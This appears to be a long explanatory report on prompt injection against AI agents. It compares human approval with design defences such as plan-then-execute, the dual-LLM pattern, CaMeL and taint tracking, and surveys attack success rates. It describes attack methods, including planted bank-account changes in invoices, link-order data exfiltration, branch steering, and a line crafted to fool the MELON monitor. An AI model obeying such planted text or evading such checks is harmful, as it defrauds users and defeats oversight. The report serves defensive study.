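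It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are consequential. Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval, which sounds harmless. Willison reports that a hijacked agent could include outside images in those emails, and that loading them could give an attacker links to the user's files. Mitchell and colleagues warn more generally that operations which look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful. Requiring approval only for consequential actions does little against an attack whose individual steps all look safe.

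### The case against fully autonomous agents

Under the security argument, agents could act alone wherever any damage would be small or reversible. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They assess levels of autonomy against values including privacy, safety, security and truthfulness, and find that risks to people grow as users give up control. They see "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms in full autonomy, but support semi-autonomous agents that people can override.

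Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example shows the value of having people in the process, but they caught the error because they had a second source of information. An officer with only the faulty display might well have believed it.

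The argument depends heavily on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for an agent that can write and run new code, because developers then no longer control what the agent can execute. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) supports the same conclusion but uses the term for an AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Lassiter and Bent describe full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, and report that no such agents are in operation.

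Programming agents such as Claude Code, which write and run code, already have the ability that defines full autonomy for Mitchell and colleagues. The invoice assistant does not, since it can only call the tools its developers gave it, but it could still send the firm's money to a thief. What an agent may do without human approval is therefore a better guide to the danger of prompt injection than whether it can write code.

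The claim of "no clear benefit" is also hard to maintain. Mitchell and colleagues themselves list greater assistance, efficiency and relevance among the possible benefits of more autonomy. Since they wrote in February 2025, it has become common for programmers to use agents that write and run code. One could still reasonably argue that the harms outweigh the benefits, but that requires weighing them for each use, and the answer may differ between an agent working on a test project and one with access to a bank account.

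One reply is that people can worry about autonomy without opposing capable agents, because, as Feng and colleagues argue, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) replies more directly. It argues that people should generally be free to use an agent wherever they may go online themselves, and that websites should need a good reason to block it. The paper accepts that agents create risks, including prompt injection, but says it is defending agents with a limited scope, authenticated credentials and a duty of loyalty to their users. It considers how much access to allow to be the open question, because heavy investment in agents is already under way.

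Limiting an agent's scope reduces the damage an attacker can do, but credentials and a legal duty of loyalty do less against injection. A credential shows a website whose agent has arrived, and a hijacked agent still carries it. A duty of loyalty may help the user recover losses, but a model that treats an attacker's text as its user's instructions will keep breaching that duty with no sign that anything is wrong.

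### Checks that need no person

Even if every step of the security argument holds, it shows only that something outside the model must authorise dangerous actions, and that need not be a person. David C recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't use a language model, but he doesn't call for human approval. In the theorem, any trusted source that can tell a genuine supplier from a thief would be enough. For example, a bank could stop many frauds without consulting anybody if it refused payments when the account holder's name didn't match the supplier's.

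OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, is a check of this kind. It limits the outgoing network requests through which a hijacked ChatGPT could send private data to an attacker. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers, but Willison welcomes the mode because the limits are fixed and nothing a model outputs can override them. The restrictions make ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's head of security says the mode is meant for people at elevated risk.

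Fixed rules can also have gaps. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul built a site whose links, followed in the right order, spelled out private details about the user. Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened. A person approving each page might also have missed the leak, because each link looked ordinary.

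The case for an automated reviewer is less clear because it is also a language model, so the doubts about whether models can separate instructions from data apply to it too. Showing the reviewer less of the untrusted text gives an attacker fewer chances to influence it, but may hide evidence it needs. Willison remains unconvinced by protections that rely on AI and prefers the fixed limits of a sandbox.

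The theorem also applies to people. A bookkeeper who sees only the supplier's message and the proposed change has the same evidence as the assistant, and no reasoning from that evidence can distinguish an honest supplier from a thief. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's instructions for generating their test emails required claims that "would fool a careful human reader". Approval therefore helps only if the person has information that the agent lacks, or can get it.

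### What a person can add

Users may know what they meant to permit, but they tend to delegate in casual, ambiguous language, so the agent has to guess how far its permission extends. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this without any attacker. A user put an agent in charge of one kind of task for a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something outside it. The user could have said at once whether each request was allowed, but with no earlier requests to go by, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of them and GPT-5.4 carried out 36.2%. The figures fell to 7.0% and 24.5% after a run of ordinary requests had shown what the user had in mind.

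Users can put some of this knowledge into their instructions in advance. In a related test, an email thread asked the agent to do one task it was authorized to do and also to write to an outside contact, which it was not authorized to do. GPT-5.4 wrote to the contact in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed sign-off, neither model wrote to the contact, and the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%. A clear rule can therefore replace many approvals, but only in situations the user anticipated.

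A person can also use channels that the attacker does not control. The bookkeeper can phone the supplier on the number already on file, or ask finance in person whether it approved the change. This gives the firm the outside evidence that the theorem requires. Software could do part of this, for instance by sending a confirmation request to a contact the supplier registered earlier. A person is more useful in unusual cases, because they can decide whom to ask and notice when an answer sounds wrong.

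The approval prompt is useful only if it gives the person something to check. If the hijacked model writes the description of its own action, the bookkeeper may see "update supplier details as agreed" and approve it. The harness should instead show the old and new account numbers, taken directly from the tool call, and show that the change came from an email. The bookkeeper still has to make the phone call, and how often people do more than click is a separate question.

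Human approval also provides accountability. Feng and colleagues note that a lack of user involvement in high-stakes work can create accountability and legal problems. A named person who approves a payment can explain the decision and has a reason to take care over it. Approval also keeps the user in control. Ye and colleagues object that when a model learns to refuse whatever looks dangerous, control moves from the user to the model's judgment, and a required approval keeps the decision with the user. But accountability does not help anyone detect fraud. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of requests without the time or means to check them will still be blamed for the fraudulent one.

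## The case for relying on design: how ReAct and other agent designs affect reliability and control

A third group of researchers would change the agent itself so that people have less to check. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that an injection's persuasiveness no longer matters if the design rules out the effects it aims for. People then decide only the few cases that the design cannot settle.

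Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they run on current language models. They ask what useful agents developers can build by giving up some generality. How much this sacrifices depends on the benefits of ReAct, the usual design, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

### How ReAct works

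Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined two abilities that researchers had mostly studied separately: reasoning in writing and taking actions. At step *t*, the model's context is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Each *o* is an observation that arrives from outside, such as the user's request or a tool's result. Each *a* is an action the model has taken. The model picks its next action with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), so its choice can depend on anything in the context *c*ₜ.

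An ordinary agent chooses from a set *A* of tool calls. ReAct adds *L*, the set of all possible text, so the model chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. A tool call acts outside the model and returns a new observation. Text from *L*, called a thought, does neither. The harness adds it to the context, where it can guide later steps.

With the invoice assistant, the loop might run like this:

1. The first observation is the bookkeeper's request to pay the invoices that are due. The model writes a thought about looking for unpaid invoices and calls the search tool.
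2. The search returns a message from the parts supplier, and the model opens it.
3. The message enters the context, along with the attacker's paragraph about a new bank account. The model writes a thought that the supplier's record needs updating before payment.
4. The model calls the tool that edits the record, and the harness reports that the edit succeeded.
5. The model pays the invoice, and the money goes to the attacker.

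The loop itself did not malfunction. It let the model change course in response to new information, which is its purpose.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, giving it one to six worked examples. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining Wikipedia articles, ReAct gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time. Reasoning alone did slightly better (29.4%) and acting alone slightly worse (25.7%). On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, ahead of reasoning alone (56.3%) and acting alone (58.9%).

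The gains were larger in tasks that needed many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. Human experts did so 59.6% of the time.

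The researchers also examined 200 HotpotQA answers to see why they were right or wrong. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, but none when it used ReAct, because it could look things up. In 47% of ReAct's failures, the model reasoned incorrectly, sometimes because it kept repeating the same thought and action. In another 23%, a search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering. ReAct therefore made the model rely less on its memory and more on what its tools returned.

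*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains in tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the alternation of thoughts and actions. This matters less now that developers train models to reason and call tools instead of relying on worked examples. Yao and colleagues saw early signs that training would help. On smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the methods they compared when the models had only examples to go on, but the best after training on 3,000 successful runs. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes agents as running ReAct's loop, and counts reasoning, tool calls and final answers as actions.

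### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

The ReAct loop lets an agent recover when something goes wrong. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper written mostly at NVIDIA, give the example of an agent asked to plot last week's sales. It requests the data from a billing system address that has been retired and gets an error. A ReAct agent can look up the new address and carry on. An agent that cannot revise its plan may repeat the failed request forever.

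Recovering from mistakes matters more in longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability *p* and any mistake ruins the task, so the chance of completing *t* steps is *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 50-step task 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is about ln *s* / ln *p*, so its chance of success falls to half after 69 steps at 99% per step and after 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows tasks about ten times as long.

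The formula assumes that each step's accuracy is constant and independent of the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that does repair mistakes will succeed more often than the formula implies. If it fixed half of them before they did any damage, its effective error rate would be 0.5% per step, and it would complete 50 steps 78% of the time.

Errors can also lead to more errors, which lowers the figure. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and nearly all of them got the first step right. They then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers in a model's context, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

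How often an agent corrects its own mistakes depends on the model and the feedback it gets. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from only about 19% of its erroneous steps. Larger models may do much better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, finds that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. This feedback can be a failed test, an error message or a record that does not match, and a design that hides it from the model makes recovery harder.

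The same feedback gives an attacker influence over the whole task, because a planted observation stays in the context and can affect every later action. Ordinary slips are scattered and mostly just get in the way of the task, but a planted instruction can produce a series of wrong steps that all serve the attacker, each of which looks reasonable given the one before. The 61% figure doesn't measure this effect. Self-correction also cannot stop a payment that has already gone out.

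With a ReAct agent, a person can approve only one step at a time, because the model has not yet chosen the later ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that people can also steer the agent by editing its thoughts. The bookkeeper could delete the thought about updating the supplier's record before the model acted on it, but would have to read the thoughts as they appeared.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

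In plan-then-execute, the model sees only the user's request and lists the tool calls it will need. The harness then runs those calls and blocks any others. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes this as a form of control-flow integrity, which in conventional software security means preventing attackers from changing which operations a program runs and in what order.

For the invoices, the plan might be to find the ones that are due, match each to its order, and pay the matching invoices using the account in the supplier's record. When the assistant opens the supplier's message, the attacker's paragraph may well cause the model to attempt an edit to that record. The harness blocks the edit because it isn't in the plan, and the payment goes to the supplier's real account.

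A small change to the plan removes this protection. If the last step is to pay the account given in the supplier's message, the attacker's number goes into a payment that the plan allows. *SPA* (2026) describes this kind of attack, in which the agent follows the intended sequence of actions but sends the money to an account the attacker chose. A false account number is enough, so the attacker does not need to plant an instruction.

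Plans that permit broad actions give less protection against prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies files and commits to using only the commands for finding and moving them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A person can approve the whole plan at once, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests. The plan is most useful to a reviewer if it shows where each value will come from. Before any attacker's text has arrived, a bookkeeper can see that paying "the account in our records" is safer than paying "the account in the email". But the bookkeeper is approving a rule for making payments, and will not see the account numbers unless the harness shows them later.

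### Separating the planner from untrusted text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models, partly because he expected users to click "OK" on every approval prompt. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. For the invoice, this could work as follows:

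1. The privileged model asks for the supplier's message. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 is ready.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount due in $VAR1. The controller gives the message to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks to pay $VAR2 to the account in the supplier's record. The controller fills in the amount and makes the payment.

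The attacker's paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot edit a record or pay anyone. The paragraph can still make that model report the wrong amount, and the privileged model would pass on $VAR2 without seeing the error. The controller may let the privileged model see an answer from a short fixed list, such as "yes" or "no" to whether the message contains an invoice, because the attacker cannot fit a new instruction into such an answer.

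Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker might also persuade the user to copy private data out of the system by hand.

### CaMeL and taint tracking

In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a more developed system that Willison credits with addressing a flaw in his proposal. CaMeL protects both the choice of an agent's actions and the values in them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow, which is which calls run, in what order and under what conditions, from data flow, which determines the values in those calls.

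CaMeL's privileged model writes a short program using only the user's request. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model. A careless program for the invoice might be:

```
message = find_invoice_email()
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", message)
pay(account = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)
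```

The attacker's paragraph cannot add a line to this program because the program was complete before the email was opened. But the program takes the account number from the email, the same mistake that let the attack succeed against plan-then-execute.

CaMeL catches it by taint tracking: the interpreter labels each value by its source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules. Each value is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A value *z* made from *x* and *y* gets the label ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where ⊔ gives the more restrictive label, so T ⊔ U = U. The email is untrusted because outsiders can write to the firm, so everything the quarantined model extracts from it, including the account number, is untrusted too.

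Before each tool call, a deterministic policy check compares these labels with the rule for that tool. The firm might require account numbers for payments to come from the bookkeeper or its own supplier records. The interpreter would then stop this payment without having to recognise an attack or judge whether the paragraph is convincing. It could show the bookkeeper that the account number came from an email and ask them to approve an exception. Payments that comply with the rule would go ahead without an approval request.

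Other labels record who may see each value. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read something derived from both. The policy check can then block emails that would send it to anyone else. Planted text could not make the assistant send payroll data to a supplier, even one it had a good reason to email.

Taint tracking is imprecise when a language model produces the value, because it is hard to tell which parts of the input affected the output. The cautious default is to treat the output as derived from everything the model read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes newer systems that track influence in more detail, including Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources affected sensitive values in tool calls. But more detailed tracking can reintroduce the risk of prompt injection. Xiang and colleagues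 point out that AgentArmor, another such system, uses a language model to do the tracking and has it read the raw untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to mislead that model.

CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons make defences look worse than they are, because the defended agent has to finish without help while the undefended one takes actions for which a cautious user would want an approval prompt. However, Xiang and colleagues note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, so the gap would probably be wider than seven points in less predictable work.

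CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct labels and policies. It also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it does not cover malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

### How many approvals remain

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which combines taint tracking with step-by-step planning. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable, so the planning model can continue without reading it. If the model opens the variable, its later decisions count as untrusted, and consequential actions based on them need approval.

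Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, measured how many approvals different designs would need on AgentDojo. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the security rules, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, they found:

| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
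|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Taint tracking added | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

The approval counts are totals for all the tasks each agent completed, averaged over five runs. Taint tracking removed about a third of the approvals without reducing the number of completed tasks, and PRUDENTIA removed about two-thirds. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed roughly half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

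PRUDENTIA did even better on a set of browser tasks, where it needed no approvals and blocked every attack. Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But these tasks only involved commenting on a post or upvoting it, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Paying an invoice is harder because the assistant needs information from the supplier's message.

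PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This is risky when an attacker has tampered with part of a genuine message. A bookkeeper who recognises the supplier and endorses the whole message would also endorse the attacker's new account number, and the assistant could then change the record without asking again. A mistaken endorsement does the most damage when one text leads to many actions, which is also when endorsement saves the most work.

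These figures count approvals but do not measure how well people handle them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user approves legitimate actions and stops malicious ones. Fewer prompts should leave users more time for each, but the experiment does not test whether they use that time. The policy checks also cover only security. An assistant could pay a genuine invoice twice to the correct account without breaking any rule about where the account number came from.

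### Narrower designs and learned checks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns in all. CaMeL is an example of one they call code-then-execute. Besides that, plan-then-execute and the dual-model pattern, they list:

- **Action-selector.** The model only chooses from a menu of predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might link to the customer's last order or open the password settings.
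- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then get itself wrongly counted as an invoice but cannot affect how the agent treats the others.
- **Context minimisation.** The software removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it. For example, a car dealer's bot could turn a customer's question into a database search, then delete the question before writing a reply, so that the customer's wording cannot talk the bot into a discount.

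These patterns suit some jobs better than others. In ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that an email assistant could use plan-then-execute or the dual-model pattern for most tasks with little loss, because emails from strangers should rarely determine which actions it takes. They warn that planted text could still alter what the assistant writes, for instance by hiding private information in a reply.

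PROVISO also checks where values come from, but it learns the check from examples. Yan and colleagues use almost the same invoice case, in which the user asks the agent to pay account B but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. PROVISO labels the user's request as trusted and the invoice as external. A trained network then compares the proposed action with an alternative and estimates which would turn out better. PROVISO can accept the amount from the invoice but reject the recipient, and pay account B.

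On AgentDojo, agents with PROVISO completed 85.4% of tasks under attack, and the attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time. These results are strong, but nothing guarantees that the network will handle a new attack correctly, and Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to beat it. In these tests, PROVISO also tried both options in a copy of the environment before choosing one, and a firm cannot easily make such a copy of its bank's systems. Yan and colleagues recommend using PROVISO alongside other safeguards, including human confirmation of irreversible actions.

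### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of asking a programming agent to run tests and fix the failures. The agent has to read each failure before deciding which file to change, and each fix may reveal a new failure. It may also need files that its initial permissions don't cover.

A planner can add branches for situations it expects. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where even a cookie notice can interrupt a fixed plan. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. This shows that isolation can work in a difficult setting, but few users would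 accept losing over 40% of an agent's performance.

Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. The agent chooses a branch based on what appears on the screen, so misleading content can make it follow one that the planner wrote for a different situation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) reports an 89.5% success rate for such attacks against plain dual-model agents and proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do.

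Xiang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans and policies, even though this lets untrusted text influence them again. They would have a language model judge each proposed revision from a structured summary of the change, without seeing the raw text. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks harder and more resource-intensive. Their approach is closer to the vendors' automated reviewers, but it restricts much more tightly what the reviewing model can see and decide.

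### Blocked payments and corrupted amounts

Restricting untrusted data also blocks legitimate work. CaMeL's payment rule for AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user. Xiang and colleagues point out that when a user asks the agent to pay a bill from a particular sender, this rule would block the payment if the account details are in the sender's email. It would also block a payment to a supplier that really had changed banks.

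Better labels cannot remove this problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent that cannot tell an honest message from a fraudulent one must risk mishandling one of them. A strict policy errs by refusing honest messages. If an agent mostly handles outsiders' requests, nearly every action could then become an exception, and a person would again have to approve almost everything.

Labels can also accumulate until the agent can do very little, because once it has read one untrusted message, all its later decisions may count as untrusted. *APPA* (2026) tries to solve this by giving the agent a permitted way to recover from a blocked action instead of ending the task. In its tests, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These results are encouraging, but they apply only to the policies and simulated workplaces tested.

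Restrictions sometimes make agents more useful. In *Environment Steering* (2026), rules on data flow raised the average task success rate on AgentDojo by 12.7% and lowered the attack success rate by 23.7%. Kolluri and colleagues saw a similar improvement in their browser tests, because planted instructions often confused the undefended agent. For Kimi K2.5, which already did almost perfectly on AgentDojo, the rules in *Environment Steering* stopped every attack but also blocked some safe actions. As models get better at ignoring planted text, such restrictions help less in everyday use, though they would still protect the agent when an attack gets through.

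Planted text can also corrupt an action that the policy permits. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price online and finds a planted page that lists a much higher one. CaMeL's rule protects the recipient but not the amount, so the payment goes through. A firm can prevent similar invoice fraud by requiring the amount to match the order in its own accounting system, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

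Other decisions depend on what the user wants. A user who asks for a summary of "urgent" emails might mean those with a deadline tomorrow or those with a particular label, and Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would have to ask which. They suggest that the agent ask such questions at the start or learn the answers from earlier work, so that it interrupts the user less often.

### Slow adoption

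Most commercial agents have kept the ReAct loop and added approval steps. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 survey, found that GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist, Cursor and Codex asked for approval before writing files or running commands. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given many of these decisions to automated reviewers, which changes who approves an action but not how the agent chooses it.

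Some products use parts of the design approach, including OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, Anthropic's restrictions on Claude's web tool, and sandboxes. These are easier to add to an existing agent than a new planner is, and they leave the agent free to change its plan.

A fuller redesign takes a lot of work because someone has to label the data sources and write rules for each tool. Foerster and colleagues report that making their isolated agent useful took as much engineering as earlier computer-use agents needed. The effort is easiest to justify for a narrow, repetitive job with serious risks. The invoice assistant is a good candidate because it uses few tools and its most important rule, never to pay an account number taken from an email, is simple. Programming agents are a much harder case because they constantly have to read something before they know what to do next.

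## How often agents are hijacked, in tests and in use

Most commercial agents still read text from strangers before choosing their next action, so their safety depends heavily on how often instructions planted in that text succeed. In 2025, researchers tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In tests published in December 2026, attackers with 15 tries hijacked the most resistant models about 2% of the time and the least resistant one 94% of the time. These figures come from different kinds of test, which can affect the results as much as the choice of model does.

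### What an attack success rate measures

To measure an attack success rate, testers give an agent a task, plant text in something it will read, and decide beforehand what would count as a success for the attacker. They then run the agent many times and count the successes. *CodeIPI*, a UK AI Security Institute test of programming agents, has 45 samples, 35 with planted instructions and 10 without. The agent works in a sandbox with no outside connections, where the testers have left fake secrets as bait. The ten clean samples show whether an agent raises false alarms, because an agent that treated all text as hostile would resist every attack but be useless. No model raised a false alarm in the April 2026 results.

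The same results can produce very different percentages, depending on what the testers count. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an early public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked agents from ten AI labs. Zou reports a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Both figures can be true because attackers can eventually break every agent even if most of their chats fail. The 100% figure is more relevant to someone facing a persistent attacker, and the 4% figure to someone who receives a single malicious message.

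According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content. A model's good score as a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists attacks as an agent.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The simplest tests use a fixed list of attacks. They cost little to run and let testers compare models on the same attacks. But the list contains only known attacks, and developers can train a model or tune a filter until it handles those without making it much better at handling others.

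*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how misleading a defence's reported results can be by attacking 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two mainly address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output, and the rest address prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

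In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes candidate texts, runs them against the defended system, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this in several ways. In one, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful texts. In another, they trained the attacking model on the scores its texts received. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

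Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks text with special symbols so that the model can tell what to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the simulated office and bank, fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Of four filters that scan text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%.

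Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, the planted text probably caused it. Attacks that used no knowledge of how MELON works succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when attackers who knew how it works added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the malicious instructions.

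The successful attack messages often looked harmless. In one, the attacker claimed that a new company policy required the agent to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file. A filter that blocked such messages would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. People were also better than software at finding attacks. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

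Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, gave the attacker the filter's own confidence scores. The 90% figure is therefore not the chance that an ordinary criminal's email will work, and they accept that filters can stop cruder attacks. None of the 12 defences was designed like CaMeL, which limits what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. But the results are strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's revised emails revealed the same weakness in fixed-list testing on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

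### What repeated attempts add

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker learns nothing from failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt then has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

Anthropic publishes rates for both single and repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from November 2025, and the news site VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results for the two later models. The last column of this table shows what the formula would predict from the single-attempt rate:

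| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The real figures are all lower than the predictions, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A single-attempt rate doesn't show this variation. Suppose a model always fails in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95. Attacks succeed in 5% of scenarios on the first attempt and still only 5% after a hundred attempts. A second model that fails 5% of the time in every scenario has the same single-attempt rate, but after a hundred attempts, attacks have succeeded in about 99% of scenarios.

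A firm that chooses the first model is quite safe unless its work resembles one of the five weak scenarios, in which case it is in constant danger. Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers got through within 200 attempts in most cases, and adding safeguards lowered that share only to 57.1%.

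### The most resistant models of 2026

Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection has become the usual way to compare models. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), it contained 1,130 different attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces when Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, the lowest rate of any model tested. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as for its predecessor.

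Google has since caught up. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's December results, in which attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that anyone can download and run, 94.3% of the time. The July and December figures may come from different sets of attacks, so the small gap between Gemini and Opus 5 means little. The much larger gap between 2% and 94% matters more, since a firm that moves its invoice assistant to a cheaper open model could make it dozens of times easier to hijack.

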